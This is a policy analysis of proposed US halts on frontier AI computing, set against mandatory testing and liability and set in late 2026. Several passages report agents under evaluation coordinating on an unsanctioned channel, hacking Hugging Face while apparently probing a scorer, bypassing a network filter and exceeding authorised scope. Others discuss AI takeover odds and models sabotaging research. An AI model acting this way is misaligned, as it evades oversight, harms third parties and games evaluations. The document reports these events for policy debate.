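# National pauses on frontier AI computing compared with liability and mandatory testing

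## The three policies and the situation in late 2026

In a national pause on frontier AI computing, one country stops building the data centres that AI needs, or stops training more capable models, without waiting for other countries to do the same. Some people prefer mandatory testing, which requires developers to submit each model for examination before releasing it, or liability, which makes developers answer in court for the harm their systems cause. A government could adopt all three, but they apply at different times, which matters because of how companies make these systems.

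### How a frontier model is made and used

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Making one takes specialised chips that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Developers install tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centres, which are buildings full of servers, storage and networking equipment, along with the power supply and cooling that keep them running (Byrne, 2026, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*).

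A training run uses those chips to produce a model, which is a very large set of numbers called parameters. The parameters start at random values. The developer feeds text and other data through the model, the model predicts what comes next, and after each batch an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Most developers then add a stage called reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as writing a program and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Training can take months. Afterwards the developer runs copies of the finished model, which is called inference. Inference uses the same sort of chips for every answer to a customer and every step of an AI agent, a model that works through a task with software tools and little supervision.

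Compute is the usual word for the processing power that training and inference consume. Engineers count the total for a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them a single addition or multiplication, and the sum is simple:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of training

Nvidia's H100 chip, a 2022 model, has a peak of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that peak, 100,000 of them would together perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reach a total of 10^26 in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 10^26 operations had by then become a common legal threshold above which governments wanted to look at a model more closely. Training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, some 10,000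 times as many as GPT-2 four years earlier.

Belfield gives three reasons why compute is well suited to regulation. Outsiders can detect it, because the buildings that house it are enormous and draw a great deal of power. They can also quantify it, as in the sum above. Finally, few companies supply it. Many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three firms, whereas each of the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A government can therefore refuse a building permit, a grid connection or a shipment of chips and expect the refusal to have some effect.

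Data and algorithms are harder to control than compute. Anyone can copy a data set without removing the original, and the copy fits on drives that a person can carry. A better algorithm may be a few lines of code, or an idea that an engineer takes to the next job, so nobody can count how many rivals have it. Algorithms also limit what controlling compute can achieve. Belfield concedes that the case for controlling compute weakens if better methods sharply reduce the compute that a given ability requires, or if developers learn to spread one training run across many sites.

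People can already obtain a strong model without a frontier training run of their own, through distillation or open-weight release. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It lets a developer with far fewer chips recover part of the stronger model's ability, provided the developer can query that model enough. Open-weight release means publishing a model's parameters so that anyone can run or alter it. The developer cannot recall the copies afterwards, and users can remove the model's safeguards with a little further training.

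### When each policy applies

A halt applies before a model is trained, when nobody can measure its abilities, so the state has to act on a proxy, usually an amount of compute or electrical power. Belfield defends compute thresholds for this reason, arguing that people often learn what a model can do only after training, and sometimes only after release.

The word "halt" is used for two different measures. A construction freeze stops companies from building or expanding AI data centres but leaves existing ones running. Developers could still train new models on the chips they have, but they would have to divide those chips between training and serving paying customers. A training halt forbids the training of more capable models. Existing models would stay in use, and the halt would not by itself prevent the construction of more data centres. It would take effect at once, whereas a freeze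 would tighten only as demand outgrew the existing stock of chips. But a training halt is harder to check, because a data centre training a model looks much like one serving customers from the outside. Belfield proposes having the operators of the largest data centres report how they use their chips, and sending in auditors.

Either measure is a unilateral halt if one country imposes it on itself, whether or not its rivals do the same. A mutual pause is a halt that rival states agree on and verify. The two differ in their effect on the leading country's lead, which is the time a rival would need to reach that country's present capability. The lead stays roughly the same if a mutual pause holds, whereas the rival can catch up during a unilateral halt.

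Mandatory testing applies between training and release, when there is a model to examine. Testers can find out whether it gives usable help with a biological weapon or can break into a computer network, and whether its safeguards survive a determined attempt to get round them. In the version that Belfield calls a release gate, a regulator uses independent tests to decide whether the developer may deploy the model, and can first demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Testing and a halt can overlap. Belfield also considers requiring official approval before a training run begins, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some biological experiments. A regulator who withheld that approval from everyone would in effect impose a training halt.

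Liability applies after harm has occurred, when the injured party sues and a court decides whether the developer must pay. Under negligence, the developer pays only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays whether or not it was careless. Either rule also deters harm before any lawsuit, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to spend money on preventing them. A court knows more about the model than a regulator could have known before training or release, because the damage has already happened.

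### Misuse, loss of control and the July attack

People hope these policies will prevent two kinds of catastrophe. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm, chiefly through biological or chemical weapons or cyberattack. For example, a small group with no trained biologist might rely on a model's instructions to grow and spread a dangerous pathogen. Loss of control is harm from an AI system acting outside what its developer or operator authorised. It does not require a malicious person, and there has been a well-documented example since July 2026.

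Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large public library of AI models and data sets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI had been evaluating the agents' hacking skills.

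METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated the agents' conduct separately. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) describes about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. The episode also does not fit a simple sequence of training, testing, release and harm, because the damage reached another company while the developer was still running a test.

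### The companies' own pauses

OpenAI responded on 18 August by announcing a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, the developer of Claude, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

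In September OpenAI announced a broader pause. It said it would suspend all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, and would resume training only once it was confident of additional safeguards. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced the pause to 20 September, when an agent in a training run bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. But the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), tied it to incidents over the summer. Later that month OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its operators had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety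 tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These were small-scale, voluntary training halts. Each company chose what to stop and when to start again. To get the same result from every developer, a legislature would have to write both decisions into law.

### The November elections

AI was an issue in the US midterm elections of 3 November, mostly in the form of data centres. Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The party also gained six governorships, for a total of 30. The winning Democratic platforms in Texas, Ohio and Georgia included hard-line positions on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), and the winners in Texas and Georgia had campaigned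 partly on a moratorium.

The new Congress will face a Republican president when it convenes in January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, lists bills to pause advanced AI development, bills to require safety assessments and bills to make developers liable for hacking by their agents. It describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. The leadership has not settled its approach either. On 1 December, Senate Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as their leader over a challenger who had backed a joint committee on AI. Lau and colleagues note that Schumer has not said whether he supports one.

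AI's effect on the result is less clear than the seat counts. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) likewise found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial one. Yet *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes a Republican pollster who found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. These results probably conflict less than they seem to, because voters can rate several issues as major, and AI will still score close to nothing if the pollster asks which one mattered most. NBC's question also combined AI with data centres, so its 56% includes people who worry about their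 electricity bills but have no view on rogue agents.

The ballot measures show more clearly what voters wanted, at least near their homes. In *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, McCauley (2026) counted 46 results that limited development and one that favoured it, for the year up to 13 November. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects, as Free Press Journal reported in *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Of the 47 measures, 41 were on local ballots in ten states on 3 November, including 21 in Ohio. Twelve of Ohio's measures were city charter amendments that prohibit hyperscale facilities, the largest class of data centre, according to WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026).

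Few of these measures resemble a national construction freeze. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* found that many apply only above a set size, typically 25 megawatts of demand, or for a limited period such as 180 days, and that state law in many cases protects projects that are already approved. In September, Byrne counted 38 measures for the year and classed nine as advisory, meaning they have no legal force. The 100,000 chips in the example above would need roughly 140 megawatts with their cooling, so a 25-megawatt cap blocks a training site of that size, but it also blocks large data centres that have nothing to do with frontier models. Most of the work in existing data centres is ordinary cloud computing, as WVXU points out, although AI accounts for most of the demand for new ones.

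The industry's run of defeats ended on 1 December in Clarksville, Arkansas. *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026) reports that residents approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre already under construction. The vote was on the financing and did not directly decide whether the project would go ahead. On 8 December, Hollis, Maine, will vote on a 180-day moratorium, and on 15 December, Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on a ban on data centres that draw 25 megawatts or more.

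## The proposed national halts and the case for stopping first

A far broader ban, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, has been before Congress since March. It would stop companies from building AI data centres anywhere in the country until Congress had passed a list of other laws. Its sponsor, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced a separate bill in September with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. That bill would stop the development of more advanced models, mainly by halting training.

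### What the Moratorium Act would stop

A site can count as an AI data centre under the Moratorium Act in two ways. The first is that its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. The second is that its peak load exceeds 20 megawatts and it has the sort of equipment AI chips need, either liquid cooling or the ability to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. The 20-megawatt threshold applies only to the second test, so a 10-megawatt site that runs AI models could fall under the freeze. A 30-megawatt supercomputer that only forecasts the weather could too.

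Both figures are low by the standards of frontier training. Two servers with eight H100 chips each together draw about 20 kilowatts, so almost any rack built for AI would meet the density test. A 20-megawatt site holds about 14,000 H100s, which would take about 200 days to finish a 10^26-operation training run that 100,000 H100s complete in 29 days.

The freeze covers construction and upgrading at new and existing sites. Neither may "commence or proceed", so work on half-finished data centres would have to stop, whereas state law often protects approved projects from the local measures. The bill does not define upgrading, but its definition of a data centre includes equipment such as server racks, so replacing old chips with faster ones would probably count. If a court read "upgrading" more narrowly, companies could keep adding computing power in existing buildings, and the freeze would be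 much less effective.

There is no expiry date. The freeze would last until Congress had enacted laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, so that they are safe and effective;
- workers benefit from AI, through policies that prevent job losses and share the companies' wealth with the public;
- data centres built afterwards do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and are subject to a local right of approval or refusal.

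One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. The list does not legally bind a later Congress, which can repeal any statute. But if Congress does nothing, companies now keep building, whereas under the Moratorium Act they would stay stopped, and a president could prolong the halt by vetoing a bill to end it. The first condition is also a form of mandatory testing. Sanders wants the halt partly as a way to get that testing, and a senator who cared only about testing could vote for it directly, without the labour and energy conditions.

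The bill would also require the Commerce Secretary, from the day it took effect, to block shipments of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI use to any country without comparable laws. The sponsors' stated aim, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), is to stop a global race. The ban would also make it harder for American companies to build abroad what they could not build at home. The United States itself would not meet the bill's standard on the first day, because the moratorium would last only until Congress passed such laws.

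Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on 24 June. Nine other Democrats cosponsored it, according to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists no cosponsors for the Senate bill in the spring. Neither bill has left committee as far as the public record shows, and both will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

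### What it would leave running

The Moratorium Act does not limit training on existing chips. The July attack on Hugging Face would have been just as possible under the Act, because OpenAI's agents ran on existing computers.

The bill's reporting rules have the same gap. The Energy Secretary would publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre, covering at least eleven subjects, including water, noise, cooling chemicals, wages and financing. The list does not include the number of chips or what the operator does with them. The Secretary could issue subpoenas and send inspectors, but mostly to find out whether someone was building and how much power and water they used. A regulator would learn little from this about whether a company was training a dangerous model.

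A construction freeze would still slow frontier development eventually, because no company could repeat the growth in compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 with a fixed stock of chips. But the effect would be gradual, and better algorithms would offset part of it. A freeze is therefore badly timed as a response to a model that worries people this year, and makes more sense as a limit on what companies can train several years from now.

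### The bill against superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act applies to the models themselves. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar summarise its two main parts, which would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, and would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models.

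*Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, by Landes, reports that the pause proposed in S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. That is about half of what GPT-4 needed in 2023 and a tenth of the 10^26 threshold common in other laws. A site with 100,000 H100 chips would reach it in under three days. The pause would therefore cover every frontier developer and many companies well behind the frontier.

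Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that, once the pause ended, developers would need federal authorisation to develop or distribute an advanced model, and separate approval before deploying it. The new Department of Artificial Intelligence could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. This goes further than an ordinary training halt, which does not affect existing models.

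The definition of superintelligence is harder to apply than the compute threshold. The 3 September summary covered any system that could match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. When the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September, their release described a system that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints that release. The change from "match" to "exceed", and from a broad range to most domains, looks like an effort to keep current models out of the permanent ban.

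In TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*, a Turkish report on the bill, Caleb Max, who heads a business-friendly AI association, objects that some executives could say they had already passed the bill's threshold, which would turn it into a ban on AI generally. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for restrictions on the technology, praised the bill's reference to overpowering the government because it means lawmakers don't have to predict the technical details of a dangerous system. Both have a point. The reference names the outcome people fear, but no developer can test directly whether its model would succeed in overthrowing the government. A regulator would have to infer the answer from tests of narrower skills, such as hacking.

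The sponsors also list warning signs short of superintelligence, including the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. An adviser who helped draft the bill told reporters that the aim was to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and people have less and less control over the process.

Individuals could face penalties of up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains that companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which is forced dissolution by the government. The Moratorium Act, by contrast, contains no fines or prison terms.

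The two bills also give different people the power to end the halt. Only Congress could lift the construction freeze. The training pause would end when the new department had its rules and review process in place, so much would depend on the president. A president who did not want the department to exist could shorten the pause by issuing weak rules quickly, and one who liked the pause could prolong it by taking years over the rules.

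Employees of several AI companies endorsed the superintelligence bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The newspaper considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The bill was still in committee in November, when Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, renewed the call for a pause, a regulator and a permanent ban. The election improved the bill's chances of a hearing more than its chances of becoming law, because President Trump has resisted calls for more federal oversight.

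### Narrower measures and the states

Other politicians want to restrict data centres without stopping frontier training. In August, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, proposed a resolution to keep data centres out of residential areas and at least 2,500 feet from homes, schools and hospitals (Office of Rep. Ro Khanna, *Rep. Khanna Introduces Data Center Bill of Rights*, 2026). It also calls for preventing states from overruling communities that refuse a project, according to Engadget's *Ro Khanna calls for the right to oppose data centers*. The resolution has no legal force, and even as law it would mostly change where companies build. Khanna also plans a separate bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. In November, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called for a data-centre moratorium, as Newsweek reported on the 13th, so support for a freeze extends beyond the left.

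New York State already has a one-year moratorium on data centres, and Texas has paused grid approvals. The Texas measure works through electricity supply, so it requires no judgement about AI. In principle, it is easier to avoid than a building ban, because a company with its own gas turbines does not need the grid. Either measure applies only within the state's borders, so a developer can build in another state. A national freeze would leave only foreign sites.

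### Electricity, jobs and catastrophe

People with different aims support the halts. The Moratorium Act opens with ten findings about the dangers of AI, most of them quotations from technology executives. Six are wholly or partly about machines replacing workers. One is the estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, that AI has a 10 to 20% chance of wiping out humanity. Only one is about electricity, and it concerns a data centre in Louisiana that will use three times as much power as New Orleans.

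The sponsors shifted their emphasis further from catastrophe between March and June. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the Senate bill, they said they wanted to keep companies from releasing products that threaten "the future of humanity". The announcement of the House version replaced that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability". LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists the two bills as the same, so the sponsors changed how they presented the measure but not what it would do.

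A construction freeze would address concerns about electricity bills, because new data centres raise demand for power, but it goes further than those concerns require. A rule that made data centres pay for their own power and grid connections might resolve them while construction continued. Landes attributes the local ballot results mainly to utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, and warns against reading them as opposition to AI research.

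The jobs argument supports the freeze less well, because employers can replace workers with existing models running in existing data centres. A freeze would limit how many copies of a model companies could run, and so might raise the price of automation. A training halt would prevent models from learning other kinds of work. Both measures would slow automation without helping workers whose jobs today's models can do.

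People who worry mainly about catastrophe have the most reason to prefer a training halt, because the danger depends on what the best models can do and who controls them. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) relies almost entirely on this kind of danger, citing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and the use of AI to design new viruses.

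A coalition can win votes for a halt without agreeing on its reasons, but those reasons would affect when its members were willing to end it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist, both oppose data centres. If Congress resolved concerns about electricity prices, many of the halt's supporters would probably consider the matter closed, and those who feared a catastrophe would lose their allies before anybody had made the models safer.

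### Four ways to slow the frontier

The bills contain little detail on how a government would check that companies had stopped. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, contains much more. The project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its staff spent about a week on the proposals and call them tentative. They are concerned about existential risk, chiefly that AI systems will irreversibly take control from people. They offer four options for "pacing", by which they mean controlling when AI above a given level of capability is developed. Pacing can include a complete halt.

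The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government would require each company to use all of its compute for inference for outside customers and to leave any unused compute idle. A company cannot train a frontier model on chips that are serving customers, but it still earns money from them. Auditors would check only whether the outside use was real. A company could get round the pause by having an outside firm use its models to generate training data and then buying the data back, or by saving its customers' conversations to train on later. The group would ban both. It concedes that companies could still stockpile training data for use after the pause, and that their engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run models.

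The second option lets some training continue. Companies would have to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. A company with 100,000 H100 chips could then use up to 5,000 for capability work. A 10^26-operation training run would take about 19 months on those 5,000 chips, compared with 29 days on all 100,000.

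Companies could cheat by labelling ordinary research as safety research, and often nobody could prove otherwise, because much research is both. To discourage this, the group would make companies publish the code and results. A company that used the safety share to improve its products would then be paying for research that helped its competitors. But if companies had to publish everything, they would keep their best models and methods out of experiments that competitors could read. The group would therefore begin with a safety share of about 5%, allow auditors to approve exceptions, and raise the share towards 25% if the work proved useful. The government would also measure the models' capabilities and adjust the shares if progress remained too fast.

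A third option is to let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Developers increasingly rely on their newest model to help build the next one, and the delay would slow that cycle. It would also postpone the point at which a model could sabotage the research or shape its successor to share its goals. Customers would normally get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it, so the public would see what was coming. People who doubt that AI will speed up AI research have little reason to object, because if they are right, the rule would barely slow development. But auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research, which is harder than counting chips. The group recommends either this rule or the minimum shares, but not both.

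Its fourth option, and its preferred one if the government could carry it out well, is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate how likely each company was to cause a catastrophe over a coming period. A company above the limit would have to slow down or make some other change, such as withdrawing a suspect model, improving its monitoring or switching to a less efficient design that people can understand better. A fixed share of compute gives companies no incentive to make those other changes.

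To illustrate the ceiling, the group supposes that at full speed the industry would take a year and a half to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that period at 75%, and thinks a risk ceiling could reduce this to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. With three frontier companies, that would mean limiting each company's risk to roughly 1% per month.

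The last figure depends on how long the period lasts. If three companies each run an independent 1% risk every month, the chance of avoiding a takeover for n months is 0.99^(3n), which falls to 60% after about 17 months. But a slowdown makes the period longer. If it lasted 30 months, each company would have to stay below about 0.6% a month to keep the total risk of a takeover at 40%. For comparison, a 75% risk over 18 months is equivalent to about 2.5% per company per month.

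All of these numbers are the group's own judgements, offered "for the sake of example". Nobody has measured the chance of an AI takeover, and someone who puts it at 5% if development continues at full speed has far less to gain from slowing down. The figures show how much danger the group would accept. It notes that American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure condition a chance of one in a billion per flight-hour. Its own ceiling on risk, which is far from safe, reflects what it thinks one country can achieve while a rival keeps going.

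The ceiling also needs institutions that do not exist yet. METR already reviews risks at AI companies that give it access, but its reports do not include the numerical estimates a legal limit would require. Companies would press the assessors for favourable results, and a government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked. The group accepts these objections, so it would start with the cruder options and work up to the ceiling.

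Its members put the risk of a takeover at 75%, but they disagree about whether to halt immediately. They are confident that strict limits would be right once companies would rather dismiss all their human programmers than give up AI, and their median forecasts for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. Some think strict limits today would be clearly good, while others expect them to be neutral or only slightly good. All would start trials of moderate limits now.

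### Why a country might stop before its rivals

The basic argument for stopping first is that a country months ahead of its rivals can use some of that time to find out whether its models are safe, and still not fall behind. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months in raw capability, and at about a year if the United States stopped and China had to continue alone. If China came close to overtaking it, the United States could resume development.

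For a halt to work, the government must let training restart well before the rival catches up, because a training run can take months. The country therefore cannot use up its whole lead. Somebody must also use the time for safety work. The 25% research share is meant to ensure that, but the Moratorium Act has no equivalent.

The second argument is that a halt would also slow Chinese developers, who make part of their progress by distilling American models and adopting methods that American companies discover. If the frontier stopped moving, they would have nothing newer to copy. The group therefore expects them to take longer to catch up than the present gap suggests. But its simplest option, which would have American companies offer all their compute to outside customers, might help Chinese developers at first by letting them use existing models more, though it would not give them a better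 one. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how much they still have to learn from models that are already available.

Theft is a separate problem from distillation, because a thief takes the model itself. The group believes American AI companies are far from able to keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. Suppose a company trains a model six months ahead of its rival, but a spy steals the parameters in the fourth week. The company's real lead was four weeks. If it had spent three months on security before training the model, it might have kept the remaining three months of its lead. Slowing down could therefore produce a longer lead at the highest levels of capability, where it matters most. This works only if security improves during the delay, so the case for a pause with security requirements is much stronger than the case for a pause alone. None of the halt bills'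 published summaries includes such a requirement.

Advocates also value a domestic halt as practice. A government that had placed auditors inside its own companies would know which checks work and could offer other countries a tested system. China might adopt similar limits out of concern for its own safety, without any treaty. If it did not, the government could still use that experience when relations improved. Starting early also has a political advantage, because a government that plans to wait for a clear danger signal may change its mind, or may still be arguing about whether the signal has appeared when the next and more dangerous milestone arrives.

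Perhaps the clearest advantage of a halt over the alternatives is that it is easier to enforce. Whether a company is using its chips for customers is a yes-or-no factual question. The same rule applies to every company, so an official has little room to favour one, and a bribe to overlook a violation is easier to expose than a bribe for a lenient opinion about risk. The group believes the United States could impose a pause now with almost no preparation. A halt mainly needs auditors who can tell what the chips are doing, while mandatory testing can't start without good tests and skilled testers.

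Sanders has a more political reason. "A moratorium will give us time," he said of the data-centre bill, according to Engadget's *Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduce a bill to pause US data center construction*. He thinks Congress is far behind the technology and that a few very rich people should not settle the matter before voters can. He also distrusts the companies' promises. His office lists earlier statements by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that they would halt or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and accuses the companies of doing nothing meaningful to honour them. The accusation is too strong after the pauses of August and September. But in February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), and would no longer stop if it lacked a significant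 lead over a competitor. That supports Sanders's view that a company in a race will not hold itself back for long. Supporters of testing and liability can cite the same evidence, because it shows that some law is needed but not which one.

### Advocates who mainly want a mutual pause

Many people who want AI development to stop do not want one country to stop alone. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, asks mainly for an international treaty. This year, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. An open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause that would "include all key actors", but said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree to pause.

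The Moratorium Act relies on some of this conditional support. It cites industry leaders in favour of a pause, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said he would support one if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who favoured trying to slow down if other countries did. Neither statement endorses a halt by the United States alone.

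The AI Futures Project would also prefer an agreement with China, and wants domestic limits to become international ones as early as possible. It estimates that the United States could gain at most about a year by acting alone, compared with years and possibly decades under an agreement. It argues that the United States should still go first, because an agreement may not be available yet and a year is better than nothing. Sanders and Casar also direct the government to seek international agreements, but their pause would begin whether or not anyone else signed.

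## The case against one country stopping alone

Congressional opponents of a halt talk mainly about China. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the Moratorium Act in March, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, called the idea "idiocy" and said it "simply means China is going to move quicker", according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026). John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that a moratorium would wave a "surrender flag" to China, the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* reported.

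They agree much less about what to do instead. Fetterman wants "appropriate guardrails", according to the Latin Times. Qi (2026) reports in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* that House Speaker Mike Johnson thinks AI companies can regulate themselves, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants them held accountable for what they create. Outside government, Turner Lee and West object in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that a moratorium leaves the job of supervising the companies undone.

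Other people oppose a unilateral halt because they think it would weaken America's negotiating position, leave AI to less careful developers, or cost too much. Each objection could be right even if the others are wrong.

### Compute as the American advantage

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, gives the security argument in detail. Chinese developers have talent, data and cheap energy, but they can't get enough advanced chips. According to an analysis the company cites, Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic argues that better algorithms do not make up for this shortage, because developers find them by running experiments, which also need chips.

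The paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American companies release in 2028. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China's military hackers use them against critical infrastructure, and Chinese companies sell cheaper, slightly weaker models across much of the world. The outcome depends on whether Washington stops chip smuggling, Chinese use of American chips in foreign data centres, and distillation. The paper does not discuss a construction halt, but it predicts that the gap in compute will widen partly because America and its allies keep adding chips. A freeze would end the American part of that growth.

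A similar argument follows from *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China between 4.6 and 4.8 million, excluding smuggled chips. He considers these totals less important than whether China can gather enough chips in one place for a single developer to match the best American training runs. It probably could at the scale of 2025, when the largest American runs used about 100,000 chips. He expects China to fall behind only later, when a frontier run needs millions. A long American construction freeze could keep China from falling behind, because the largest American runs would stop growing at a size that China can reach.

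In *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift*, the economist Daniel Lacalle (2026) accepts that the United States has most of the world's AI compute, but argues that how fast a country adds compute matters more than how much it has. By his figures, a 100-megawatt data centre takes less than 12 months to build in China and about 24 in the United States. He writes that China's main constraint is chips, while America's is power and politics, and that a moratorium would tighten the American constraint.

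But if China's main constraint is chips, an American freeze would not relax it, because the export controls would stay in force and the Moratorium Act would add to them. The security argument is therefore much stronger against a freeze that came with looser export controls than against the one Sanders proposes. The size of the American advantage in compute also proves less than it seems to, because most of it has evidently not turned into a lead. Leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, yet Chinese models are only about six months behind, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Anthropic itself blames distillation and evasion of the export controls for the small gap.

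Anthropic also has money at stake. Tighter chip controls and a ban on distillation would hurt its Chinese competitors, while a freeze would limit its own growth. It listed its shares on 19 November, as the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a large campaign fund paid for by the AI industry backs the White House's preference for building without limits. But commercial interest does not explain everything Anthropic says. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the industry to slow down, and he set out what legislation should include in a recent essay that Mowshowitz describes in *AI #197*.

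### Would China move quicker?

Warner's remark could be read in three ways, each of which needs different evidence. It could mean that Chinese developers would make faster progress than they do now, that they would gain on the United States without speeding up, or that they would be the first to reach some dangerous capability.

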